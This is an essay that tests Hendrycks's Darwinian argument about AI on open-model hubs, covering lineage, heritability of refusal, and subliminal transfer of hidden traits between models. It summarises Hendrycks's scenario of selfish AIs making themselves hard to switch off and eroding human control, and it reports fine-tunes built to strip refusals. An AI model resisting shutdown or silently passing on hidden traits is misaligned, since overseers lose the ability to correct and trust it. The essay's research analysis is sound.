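# Breeding or natural selection? Open AI models as a test of Darwinian arguments about AI

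## What is the Darwinian argument about AI, and why test it on open models?

The Darwinian argument about AI is that natural selection will act on AI systems much as it acts on living things, and that the systems it favours will tend to be selfish. The best-known version is a 2023 forecast by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Most of the forecast concerns systems far more capable and independent than those of 2023, but parts of it can be tested now because many AI models are already public. On a few websites, chiefly Hugging Face, people download models, alter them and upload the results by the million, and some variants spread much further than others. The public record can provide at least a partial answer to whether this amounts to natural selection and whether it rewards selfishness.

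### Lewontin's three conditions

The theory behind the argument is older than AI of the present kind. The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles:

1. **Variation.** The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Differential fitness.** Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
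3. **Heredity.** A parent's contribution to later generations correlates with the contribution of its offspring.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population evolves. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

The list applies far outside biology because it specifies so little. Lewontin names no mechanism of inheritance, and says that a population would evolve just as well if the correlation between parent and offspring came from culture. He also doesn't specify why one variant leaves more offspring than another. Resources don't have to be scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo natural selection if one of them divides faster.

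The individuals don't have to be alive either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under some conditions the mutants multiplied faster than the original and came to dominate the mixture. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The mutant was fitter only in the surroundings that the experimenters had set up, and this dependence on surroundings also matters when the surroundings are a website and its users.

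Lewontin also complained that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection on molecules, cells, populations and species, but almost no direct evidence for it. Similarly, work on selection in AI has so far produced more theory than observations.

The third condition also has two versions, which need different evidence. Lewontin's 1985 version, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, requires only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits. He calls the three conditions necessary and sufficient, so any trait that meets them may be expected to evolve. The 1970 version makes the stronger demand that successful parents tend to have successful offspring. An altered AI model could keep nearly every ability of the model it came from and still find no users, which would satisfy the 1985 version but count against the 1970 one. The same chapter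 reads Lewontin's summary as a conditional statement: evolution follows if the conditions hold, but one has to investigate whether they hold in a given population.

### Hendrycks's argument, step by step

*The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (Hendrycks, 2023), written for general readers, begins with a story. A chief executive gives an AI assistant small jobs, such as drafting emails and suggesting purchases. The assistant does them well, so the executive hands over the whole inbox, then the bank accounts, then open-ended goals such as designing the next product. Companies that give their AI less autonomy fall behind, and eventually autonomous AI corporations run the economy. Nobody in the story intends this outcome, but each step looks sensible to someone watching competitors.

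A more formal version appears in a set of lecture slides. There Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will vary. Different people want different things from them, and several systems working in parallel have advantages over a single one.
2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones. Developers copy a model outright, modify it, or let one system learn from the behaviour of another.
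3. Some variants will spread more than others, because people and the environment will pick the fitter ones.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI. Its strength depends on how much competition and variation there is, and Hendrycks expects a lot of both, enough for selection to become a dominant force in AI development.
5. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AIs of the future will therefore tend to be selfish, and human control will erode.

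Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it increases a thing's own propagation at the expense of others, and he says that no intent is needed. His example in the magazine article is an AI that automates a task and leaves a person without a job. By that definition, almost any labour-saving machine would be selfish. For open models, it is more useful to define a selfish trait narrowly, as a heritable trait that increases a model's spread at the expense of the people who use or host it. A model that spreads because it serves its users well is not selfish in this sense, even if it displaces many rival models.

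The argument needs two premises, which Hendrycks lists separately. The *dominance premise* is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, and the *selfishness premise* is that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour. One could hold without the other. If open models varied, inherited traits and spread at very different rates, but the variants that spread were simply the ones that run on a cheap laptop, something like the dominance premise would hold for open models with no sign of selfishness. If a few models carried traits that spread at their users' expense, but nearly all change in the population came from what companies decided to release, selfish traits would exist but selection would hardly matter.

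Hendrycks supports the dominance premise with the example of recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what a social media site or streaming service shows next. He says companies keep and refine the algorithms that hold attention and drop the rest, and that platforms that refuse addictive methods lose out to platforms that use them. He doesn't measure this, but if he is right, the example shows competition spreading a trait that harms users. It is much weaker evidence that the process was beyond anyone's control, because the companies selected for attention and got it, while the harm fell on users, who weren't doing the selecting.

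The selfishness premise has better support, at least in biology. Lewontin describes a mutant form of the mould *Neurospora* in which abnormal mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) take over, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal ones. In another mould, *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle outcompetes the normal kind within the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so the two persist in a stable mixture. Selection therefore favours things that spread at their host's expense, but it can also work against them when the host's survival is at stake.

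Hendrycks acknowledges that cooperation is also common in nature, but argues that none of the usual explanations for it would protect people. In his view, advanced AIs would gain little from returning our favours, they would share too little information with us to treat us as kin, and groups of AIs would side with each other. These arguments concern systems that can act on their own, so they have little bearing on a model that sits on a server until somebody downloads it.

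Much of the dispute is about the gap between the third and fifth steps. Lewontin's conditions don't require selfishness. A dairy herd meets all three: cows vary in how much milk they give, daughters take after their mothers, and the farmer breeds from the best milkers. The herd evolves to give more milk. In the slides Hendrycks writes that "humans and the environment will select fitter models". Selection by either can meet the conditions, but which of them does the selecting may determine what evolves.

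### Selection by nature and selection by people

Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with a chapter on domestic animals and plants, including a long discussion of pigeons. He turned to natural selection only in the fourth chapter, where he compared its power with that of selection by man. He distinguished three kinds of selection.

In *methodical selection*, a breeder chooses parents to produce a result they have in mind. For example, someone who wants a pigeon with a larger tail breeds from the birds with the largest tails for several years.

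In *unconscious selection*, people keep and breed from the animals they like best without planning to change the breed, but their choices change it over time anyway. A shepherd who eats the bad-tempered sheep and keeps the calm ones will eventually have calmer sheep, whether or not the shepherd intended that.

In *natural selection* no one chooses at all. The conditions of life settle which variants leave offspring.

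Artificial selection consists of methodical and unconscious selection. In the heading of the chapter *Selection by Man* in a later work, Darwin notes that domestic animals have changed through unconscious selection as circumstances slowly changed, so large effects do not require a plan. He also notes that when people select, the parts they value most differ greatly. This comes close to a test, because if people are selecting, varieties should differ most in whatever people care about. A population full of differences that nobody asked for would need another explanation.

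"Natural selection" therefore has a wide sense and a narrow one. The wide sense, Lewontin's, covers any process that meets the three conditions, including the dairy farm. The narrow sense covers only selection in which no one chooses which variants reproduce, and *blind selection* is a clearer name for it. Hendrycks's first four steps establish, at most, selection in the wide sense, but the biology behind the fifth step comes largely from the wild, where selection is blind. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this point when they reply that AI development looks more like domestication. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish a "breeder scenario", in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem scenario", in which selection arises from an open environment.

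Hendrycks has a serious reply available. The chief executive in his story chooses at every step, but a company that chose otherwise would go under. If competition leaves people only one option they can survive, their choices may act much like a drought or a predator, and calling the process breeding would overstate their control. Whether people are in that position is a factual question, and the answer can vary by setting. A hobbyist picking a model for a weekend project is under less pressure than a firm with a close competitor.

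### Model hubs and derivative models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The weights are the model's trained parameters, a very long list of numbers that holds most of what the model has learned. People share these models on public sites called model hubs. The largest is Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models there for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

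Many of these models are derivatives, which means that somebody made them out of an existing model. There are four ways to do it.

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on new material, for instance medical questions or a particular style of conversation. The child starts from its parent's weights and ends up with altered ones.
- **An adapter** is a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of the original model. The original stays as it was.
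- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, so that the child has several parents.
- **Quantization** compresses a model by storing its weights with less numerical precision. The child is close to a copy of its parent, but it needs less memory and runs on cheaper machines.

A family of models starts from a base model, usually made by a company or a laboratory. A lineage is a chain of models in which each derives from the one before. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. In their data, its family consists of the base model and 146 derivatives, and spans five generations. Eighteen of the derivatives come directly from the base model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. Only two of those eighteen, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, and one had many more than the other. Drawn as a diagram,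 the family looks very much like a pedigree, which is no doubt part of why people apply Darwin's ideas to AI.

Researchers of open models define descent strictly. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) were instructed to count a model as derived only if its makers started with another model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. Hendrycks defines inheritance more broadly, so that a model also inherits something if it imitates another's behaviour, or if its makers train it from scratch but reuse a successful design or dataset. The lineages recorded on model hubs therefore cover only part of the inheritance his argument allows, though that part is the easiest to check.

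### Why hubs suit a test

Testing for selection requires knowing which models descend from which, how the variants differ, and which of them spread. Model hubs publish some information on all three. On Hugging Face, a model's page can include a tag that identifies its parent and how it was derived. Other entries list the model's task, licence, languages and creation date. The site also shows downloads and likes, and anyone can use the parent tags to count a model's derivatives. Researchers who doubt a model's description can download the weights and run it.

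Outsiders can see almost none of this inside companies. Laufer and colleagues point out that people can use a closed model through a chatbot or a programming interface while its weights, code and training data stay hidden. Companies also rarely reveal the versions they tried and dropped. Without seeing those failures, outsiders cannot tell whether a surviving version was selected from competing variants or came out as its designers intended.

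Hubs are also a fair place to test the argument by Hendrycks's own standards. In his slides, he counts running a downloaded model as copying and fine-tuning as modification, and both are common on hubs. If his three conditions hold anywhere in AI today, they should hold there.

The records are incomplete, however. Laufer and colleagues could count only family ties that someone had logged. They treat models of different sizes from the same series as unrelated when each appears as its own base model, even though one company made them all. Only about 67 per cent of the models have a model card, a page that describes the model and how its makers trained it. Creation dates are reliable only from March 2022, when the site began to track them.

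Mathematical treatments of model families tend to assume that these problems don't occur. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, and it assumes that no intermediate generation is missing. Models on real hubs can violate both conditions, since merged models have several parents and a developer may fine-tune a model twice but upload only the second result. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) has to put models with missing lineage information in the same category as base models, so a model derived from another can be mistaken for a base model.

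"Spread" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to how often a model is downloaded or how many other models are derived from it. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit images, while the model with the most offspring was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A widely downloaded model can have few descendants. Which of the two models is fitter depends on the measure, so a claim about selection is hard to assess without a stated measure.

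### What hubs cannot test

Hendrycks worried mainly about rival companies, governments and armies, and about autonomous agents to which people hand over decisions because they would lose out if they didn't, rather than about hobbyists. In his account, selfish AIs win partly by making themselves hard to switch off, once power grids or the internet depend on them. A model on a hub lacks that protection. It has no money of its own, and a user who dislikes it can delete it and try another within the hour.

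This limits what a negative result could mean. If open models showed no tendency towards selfish traits, Hendrycks could fairly say that the pressures he described were absent. The result would still count against the stronger form of his claim, that meeting the three conditions is nearly enough to make some misalignment inevitable. A positive result would be more striking, because if selfish traits spread where users can inspect the models and easily stop using them, that would be a bad sign for settings where users can do neither.

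The dominance premise is easier to test on a hub than the selfishness premise, but the results for either premise generalize poorly to AI developed elsewhere. Even if selection by users explains much of the change among open models, a company that trains its next model from scratch, following a plan made a year in advance, could still be doing something closer to engineering than to evolution.

### Three readings of the record

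On one reading, open models already undergo natural selection in the narrow sense. People download and fine-tune the models, but so many people do this for such different purposes that together they act as an environment, and no one decides what the population becomes. Selfish traits could then spread for the same reason they spread in moulds.

Another view is that open models undergo dispersed breeding. Thousands of people each keep the models that suit them, a few with a goal and most without one, and the population shifts toward what they prefer. On this view, selection is real and possibly strong, but it is what Darwin called unconscious selection, and a trait that hurts users would spread mainly where they don't notice it.

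On the last reading, selection of any kind plays a small part. Developers put most traits into their models on purpose, and a handful of companies decide which base models exist. Much of the rest is luck, because people copy what others have already copied, with little regard to quality. Models would then become popular much as some surnames become common, and we could learn little from the traits of popular models about what helps a model spread.

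## What is an offspring on a model hub, and does it inherit its parent's traits?

All three readings depend on being able to count a model's offspring and tell whether they take after their parent. Counting is easy with mice, because a litter of five is five new mice. But a model is a file of numbers. People can copy the file, change some of the numbers, or put part of it into another file, and it isn't obvious which of these is reproduction.

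### What counts as one individual

Downloading a model is the most literal kind of copying on a hub, but it is closer to growth than to reproduction. The bacteria in Lewontin's broth also make near-identical copies, and biologists call that reproduction, but each new bacterium can divide in turn and pass on any mutation it carries. A downloaded model usually does neither. Users fetch the file from the hub rather than from each other, so even after a million downloads, new copies still come from a single page. The copies are also identical, so there are no differences for selection to act on. Downloads are like a tree's leaves rather than its seedlings. They may still lead to more offspring, as a leafy tree may set more seed, because a popular download gives more people the chance to alter the model.

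A derivative model has its own page, where other people can download it or build on it. It also differs from its parent, and its own derivatives can inherit the difference. That makes it much more like an offspring. People do the copying in both cases. Whether that matters to the Darwinian argument is a separate question.

Some uploads are hard to classify as offspring. If someone uploads an unaltered copy of a model under a new name, the copy becomes a second source of that model, so the upload is reproduction without variation. Quantization is nearly the same.

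Counting quantizations as copies rather than offspring would cut the number of children of the base model in IBM's Granite 3.1 family from eighteen to five. It would not remove any later generations, because all 128 of the more distant derivatives descend from two of the fine-tuned children. Laufer and colleagues leave quantizations and adapters out of their main comparison of relatives for a similar reason: these are far less likely to have derivatives of their own.

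It makes more sense to treat a lineage as the record of what its members did than as an individual in its own right. Families do grow, and the ten largest in Laufer and colleagues' data followed S-shaped curves, like many innovations that spread through a network. But selection among families would also require them to produce new families that resemble them, and it is hard to say what that would look like. When a company trains its next base model from scratch, no recorded tie connects it to the old one.

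The reusable part is a better candidate. Users can download an adapter separately and often load it onto a close relative of the model it was trained for. Parts can also spread without a file of their own. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work with *task vectors*, the differences between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Adding a task vector to a model can improve it at the task, and subtracting the vector can make the model forget the task. Merging can carry patterns of this kind from one model into another, and a pattern could keep spreading after everyone has stopped using the model it came from. If models have anything like genes, these patterns are probably the closest match. They are hard to trace in practice, because hubs list adapters but don't record which patterns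 of weights ended up in which models.

The uploaded model is the most workable choice of individual for a test on public records. A derivative is its offspring, and each act of derivation is one generation, so generations have no fixed length. A parent also stays available after its children appear, so a three-year-old base model can compete with its own great-grandchildren to be fine-tuned next.

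Most families are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 parent-child pairs linked by fine-tuning, but only 40,922 chains that reach a grandchild and 10,965 that reach a great-grandchild. Each fine-tuned model in this count has a single parent, so only about one in five has a recorded grandparent. A few branches run nearly 40 generations deep. Depth matters because the effects of selection build up over generations, so a pigeon fancier who almost always bred from the founding pair would make slow progress.

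Merged models make generations harder to count, since one parent may be a base model and the other a great-grandchild. To measure the depth of family trees, Laufer and colleagues counted only the first parent listed on a merged model's page. They found that merges were much rarer than other derivatives, but expect that nearly all models could end up in one connected family if merging becomes popular.

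### Heritability as a slope

In everyday speech a heritable trait is one that runs in the family. A test for selection needs something more exact, namely how far differences among parents predict differences among their children. For a trait that one can put a number on, the usual measure is

$$\text{heritability} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{parent}, \text{child})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{parent})}$$

The variance measures how much the parents differ from one another, and the covariance measures how much parents and children vary together around their respective averages. The ratio of covariance to variance is the slope of the best-fitting straight line when each child's trait is plotted against its parent's. For a merged model, the mean of its parents' values replaces the single parent's value.

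Suppose three groups of models refuse 20, 50 and 80 per cent of a set of harmful requests, and their derivatives refuse 20, 30 and 40 per cent on average. The parents' mean is 50, so their deviations from it are −30, 0 and 30 points. The children's mean is 30, so theirs are −10, 0 and 10. The products of the paired deviations add up to 600, and the parents' squared deviations add up to 1,800. The slope is 600/1,800, or one third, so a 30-point gap between two parents corresponds to a 10-point gap between their children.

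Refusal also fell by 20 points overall, but that is a separate fact. The same fall could go with any slope:

| | Children of the 20% group | Children of the 50% group | Children of the 80% group | Children's mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial inheritance | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1/3 |
| Full inheritance | 0% | 30% | 60% | 30% | 1 |
| No inheritance | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The difference appears when users prefer some parents to others. If they built only on the strictest group, the next generation would refuse 40 per cent of the requests in the first case, 60 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. With a slope of zero, the derivatives would be no stricter however strongly users favoured strict models. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, separates the effect of these preferences from the general fall in refusal rates between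 parents and children.

A hundred fine-tuned versions of one base model can't be used to estimate the slope, because they all have the same parent. The slope for a given trait can also vary with the purpose of the fine-tuning. Refusal might pass almost intact to derivatives that hobbyists train to write fiction, but hardly at all to derivatives whose makers set out to remove it.

### What the hub's records show

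Laufer and colleagues carried out the largest study of inheritance on a hub. They treated each model's metadata, meaning the tags and other structured fields on its page, as the model's DNA. They used a common weighting method, TF-IDF, to turn the metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term. A term's number is higher when the term occurs more often in that model's metadata and in fewer other models' metadata. They measured the similarity of two models by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if their metadata use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. Two other measures, and the same three measures applied to model cards, gave the same broad pattern.

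Relatives were considerably more alike than random pairs, and similarity fell as the number of generations between two models grew. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Under simple inheritance with random mutation, we would expect the opposite. Suppose a parent has ten attributes and two of them, chosen at random, change in each child. Parent and child then share eight, while two siblings share only about six and a half, because different attributes usually change in each. If the same two changes occur in every child instead, siblings share all ten attributes with each other but only eight with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that models change fast and in a consistent direction. They call the direction "drift", but biologists use that word for change by chance, so *directed change* is a better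 name for differences that developers bring about on purpose or by routine.

The direction of change was clearer in individual traits. Licences changed in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 recorded inheritances, or about 48,000 times. (That total is larger than the number of fine-tuned pairs, so it presumably includes other kinds of derivative.) Most changes were from commercial or restrictive licences to permissive ones, which allow almost any use, or copyleft ones, which require later versions to keep the same terms. In a typical case, the parent has Google's Gemma licence, which restricts how people may use the model, and the child has an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which contains no such restrictions. Some of these changes may breach the parent's terms.

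Laufer and colleagues tested how consistent the direction was by finding the single ranking of the twenty most common licences that best fitted the changes. The ranking matched the prevailing direction for 132 of 140 pairs of licences and fitted 84 per cent of the individual changes. Random changes would fit their own best ranking much less well, only somewhat more than half the time.

The recorded task changed in 23 per cent of inheritances, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted one ranking of tasks, which runs from basic tasks such as extracting features or filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that this ranking follows the order in which developers usually train models. Derivatives also listed fewer languages than their parents, most often keeping English, and their model cards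 were about half as long.

A model doesn't inherit its licence through the weights. The uploader chooses it, and two people could upload the same file under different licences. 85 per cent of children keep their parent's licence, mostly a sign that uploaders tend to copy the field or respect the terms. Some matches would occur anyway, since Apache 2.0 and MIT together make up over 60 per cent of all reported licences. The task is also a label, but it reflects more about the model itself.

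Software also fills in part of the record. About 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". The phrase appears on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not on those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that particular training tools add it. Two siblings made with the same tool will share its wording even if nothing else about them matches. Changes to the website can also make models from the same period look alike, because they report the same fields.

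The parent tags may also have skewed the similarity measurements, because Laufer and colleagues don't mention removing them first. Siblings share the same parent tag, while the parent's own entry contains its name but not the tag, so the tag could make siblings look more similar to each other than to the parent. The tag could also produce some of the family resemblance by itself, because it contains the name of one particular model, and the measure gives more weight to rare terms like this. The results for licences and tasks don't depend on the similarity measure, so this objection weakens the case for family resemblance more than the case for directed change.

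The comparison of relatives also leaves out merges, where inheritance from two parents would be most interesting. The study doesn't report a slope of children's traits against their parents' traits, so its figures can't be used to estimate how much preferring one kind of parent would change the children.

### Marks of descent in the weights

A model's weights offer evidence of its ancestry that depends less on what developers enter out of habit. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) tried to reconstruct family trees from the weights alone, partly because over 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face lacked information about their ancestry. The method first measures the distance between the weights of every two models and links the closest ones. It then uses the number of extreme values among the weights to decide which of two linked models is the parent.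 That number grows while developers train a general model and shrinks while they fine-tune it for something narrow, so of two fine-tuned relatives, the one with more extreme values is usually the parent. Anyone using the method has to know beforehand which kind of training each model went through.

In a tree of 21 image models, the distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between them on the tree. On larger collections of 105 models in five families, the method placed between 83 and 100 per cent of the links correctly, including their direction. It did best when all the models were adapters of varying size and worst when adapters were mixed with fully fine-tuned models. Among five versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose makers documented its history, its only mistake was to make version 1.4 a child of version 1.3 instead of a sibling.

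Siblings' weights were further from each other than from their parent's, the reverse of the metadata result. This held even for three models that Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned in the same way with different random seeds. Fine-tuning moves each sibling's weights a short distance from the parent's, and if two siblings move in different directions, they end up further from each other than from the parent. The two results are compatible because uploaders can fill in the same form for models whose weights have moved apart. But the hub's "DNA" follows a different pattern from the weights, which determine what a model does, and only the weights look like inheritance with random mutation.

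Shang and colleagues add a check on what the weights encode. They build an extra model from the difference between a supposed parent and child, then test whether the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge fine-tuning altered add up to the parent's knowledge. If they don't, they reject the claim of descent. The method assumes that a child inherits only part of its parent's knowledge.

Still, recognising descent is different from measuring heritability. A paternity test can identify a man's daughter from stretches of DNA that have no effect on her, and it won't predict her height. Similarly, researchers could identify a model's parent almost perfectly from its weights even if the trait users care about had changed completely.

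*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* gets closer to behaviour by measuring the probability a model assigns to given answers to given questions, without examining its weights. Fine-tuning raises that probability for the examples in the training data, and a child fine-tuned on something else should keep part of the increase. To test this, the researchers trained 25 small trees of models. When given the original training examples, their main method identified the right parent for 74 per cent of models, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing in most of the trees. In 22 of 24 cases, a model fitted an ancestor's training examples better than the root model did. Differences between uploaders can't explain this, because the same team trained every model with the same settings.

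With fresh examples of the same tasks, the method found the right parent only 56 per cent of the time, and the ancestor's training showed in fewer than half of the cases. So the children inherited largely a memory of particular examples rather than a skill. Inheriting an acquired trait is routine for models and very rare in animals, though perhaps no user would notice this one.

### Do children behave like their parents?

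The broadest evidence on real hub models comes from benchmark scores. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* uses results for up to 2,934 models on about 21,000 questions from six tests. Its simplest method predicts a new model's answer to a question by averaging the answers of its close relatives. A more elaborate method estimates a profile for each model and penalises large differences between the profiles of relatives, including the parents of merged models. This second method improved the correlation between predicted and actual scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignore ancestry.

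One of the rival methods already used each model's architecture, its size and whether its makers had fine-tuned or merged it, so ancestry carries some information beyond these. But the ancestry-based method treats parents, children and merge partners alike as neighbours, so it measures whether relatives resemble each other, not how much a child's score rises with its parent's. Ability on a test also differs from the traits in the Darwinian argument, which concern how a model treats its users.

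Refusal comes closer to those. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares how often models turn down requests they should answer and comply with requests they shouldn't. Both rates varied less within families such as Llama and Qwen than between them, even across several generations and sizes. But the members of these families are successive releases from one developer, and a new release need not start from the old one's weights, so they may not be parent and child in the strict sense. The developer's data, methods and ideas of good conduct could account for the resemblance. The same study found that Falcon and Jais, two families with different training data and release dates, intervened at similarly high rates, so models can evidently resemble each other in refusal without common descent.

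When the same company makes both parent and offspring, their resemblance can mislead even if the descent is real. Suppose a cautious company releases a base model that refuses many requests, then releases a fine-tuned version that also refuses many. The company may simply have used the same safety data twice. This still counts as heredity under Lewontin's definition, which doesn't depend on the mechanism. But a hobbyist who fine-tunes the strict base model doesn't get the company's data with it, so the resemblance may vanish in the next generation. A slope calculated from the company's own models would then exaggerate what users could achieve by preferring strict parents.

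Shared training sets also distort the slope. If thousands of people fine-tune different models on one popular dataset, the children become alike regardless of parent, and the slope falls. If people tend to use one dataset for Llama models and another for Qwen models, the two groups of children differ because of the data, and the slope may rise without any inheritance. Comparing children from different uploaders removes some of this distortion, and training several different parents on the same data removes more, much as botanists grow plants from different hillsides in one garden to see which differences remain.

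Fine-tuning also generally lowers safety, which shifts the children's average but doesn't determine the slope. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced threats and sexual insults after fine-tuning on an ordinary set of instructions, although the original model had not. Five models fine-tuned in much the same way also differed in how harmful their answers were. Such random differences among children scatter the points around the line without tilting it, so estimating the slope takes more children. Random error in measuring the parents is worse, because it flattens the line and makes a trait look less heritable than it is.

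*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) has the closest thing to the right data. It ranked small text models on Hugging Face by their number of derivatives, chose typically three or four fine-tuned versions of each base, and measured how much safety they had lost. With scores for several bases and their children, one could in principle fit a line relating the children's scores to their parents'. But the study picked the children for variety and included some whose makers had deliberately trained them on harmful data or removed their refusals, so the slope would not represent the hub as a whole. With only a handful of bases, it would also be very uncertain. For now, it is reasonable to say that hub models inherit a good deal of their parents' ability, while the heritability of refusal and similar conduct is unknown.

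### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A child model can acquire a trait through its training data as well as through the weights from which its maker began. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this can happen even when the data has no apparent connection with the trait, and named the effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining numbers. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it prefers owls. The effect also occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers.

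Blank and colleagues explain much of this transfer by a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love an animal pushes the teacher's activity in that direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar push. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they undid the student's shift along its learned direction, over half of the trait disappeared. If they couldn't make a model prefer an animal by pushing its activity directly, the preference for that animal didn't transfer through the numbers either.

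The explanation also suggests why teacher and student usually have to start from the same base model. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, so one model's numbers pass on little to another. Blank and colleagues tested this with two unrelated families, Qwen and OLMo, and found that directions from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. However, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment towards subjects such as Catholicism, New York City or Stalin can cross between families through normal-looking text. Ordinary text may carry more of what different models have in common than numbers do.

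Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common kind of adapter whose "rank" sets how complex a change it can make to the model. Transfer was weak when the rank was very low or very high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent with the system prompt used in training and 12.9 per cent with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes that model in a comparison that found transfer across model families. In that comparison, related preferences tended to rise along with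 the intended one.

Even if the effect is an artifact of adapters, it could still occur on a hub, where people commonly use adapters to make derivatives. Its dependence on the prompt is a better reason for doubt, since users write their own prompts and may never trigger the trait.

A trait that lasts only one generation would matter little to evolution. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked one trait over ten generations. They fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen model until each mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Each copy then produced numbers, which were used to train a fresh copy of the original Qwen model. That model produced the numbers used to train the next, and so on. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 per cent after the first step and to 21.1 per cent by the tenth generation. The untreated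 model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation kept on average about nine tenths of the previous generation's rate.

These figures probably overstate how reliably the trait is inherited. The researchers chose two of the three starting models because much of their output was usable numbers. In another line, the first model answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly everything and left too little data to pass the trait on. Without the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift towards the trait on every question. A model can evidently carry a trait that tests of its behaviour miss, much as a person can carry a gene for a condition they don't have.

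Vo and colleagues call their chains lineages, but a hub would record all ten generations as siblings, because each began as a fresh copy of the same Qwen model. The owl preference passed sideways from one to the next, much as bacteria pass genes to neighbours that aren't their offspring. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an even less visible route, in which a model picks up a trait from the scores that another model gives its answers, though this worked only for some traits and some student models.

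A parent tag names the model whose weights a developer started from, not the model that wrote the training data or scored the answers. A slope calculated from the tags would miss traits inherited through the data or the scoring. It could also lead people to attribute those traits to the wrong model. Subliminal transfer works best between models with a common base, so it would tend to make members of one family more alike, and anyone relying on the family tree would assume they had all inherited the resemblance from the base model.

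## How would fitness be measured, and how is selection told apart from design and luck?

Inheritance matters to evolution only if some parents leave more offspring than others. On a model hub, reproductive success could be measured by downloads, likes, derivatives, later descendants or copies in use. These measures often give different results, and none of them alone shows whether a model succeeded through selection, design or luck.

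### What to count

Downloads are the easiest figure to obtain. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models and defines a download as any request for a model's files, whether by a person or a program. Programs inflate the total, especially for small models, because automated tests fetch the same files repeatedly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses. The count can also be far too low, because a company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers from its own servers may add only one to the total.

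To reduce these errors, the same study used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. For many of its results, it also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model's creation, because outdated software accounts for so many of them. That rule is reasonable for measuring current interest but poor for measuring fitness. A model can leave many offspring by reproducing for a long time, and the rule would exclude later downloads of an old model that people still choose. Some of the study's figures also credit a derivative's downloads to its base model. This is risky in a test of selection, because the parent then gets credit for something the derivative's developer added.

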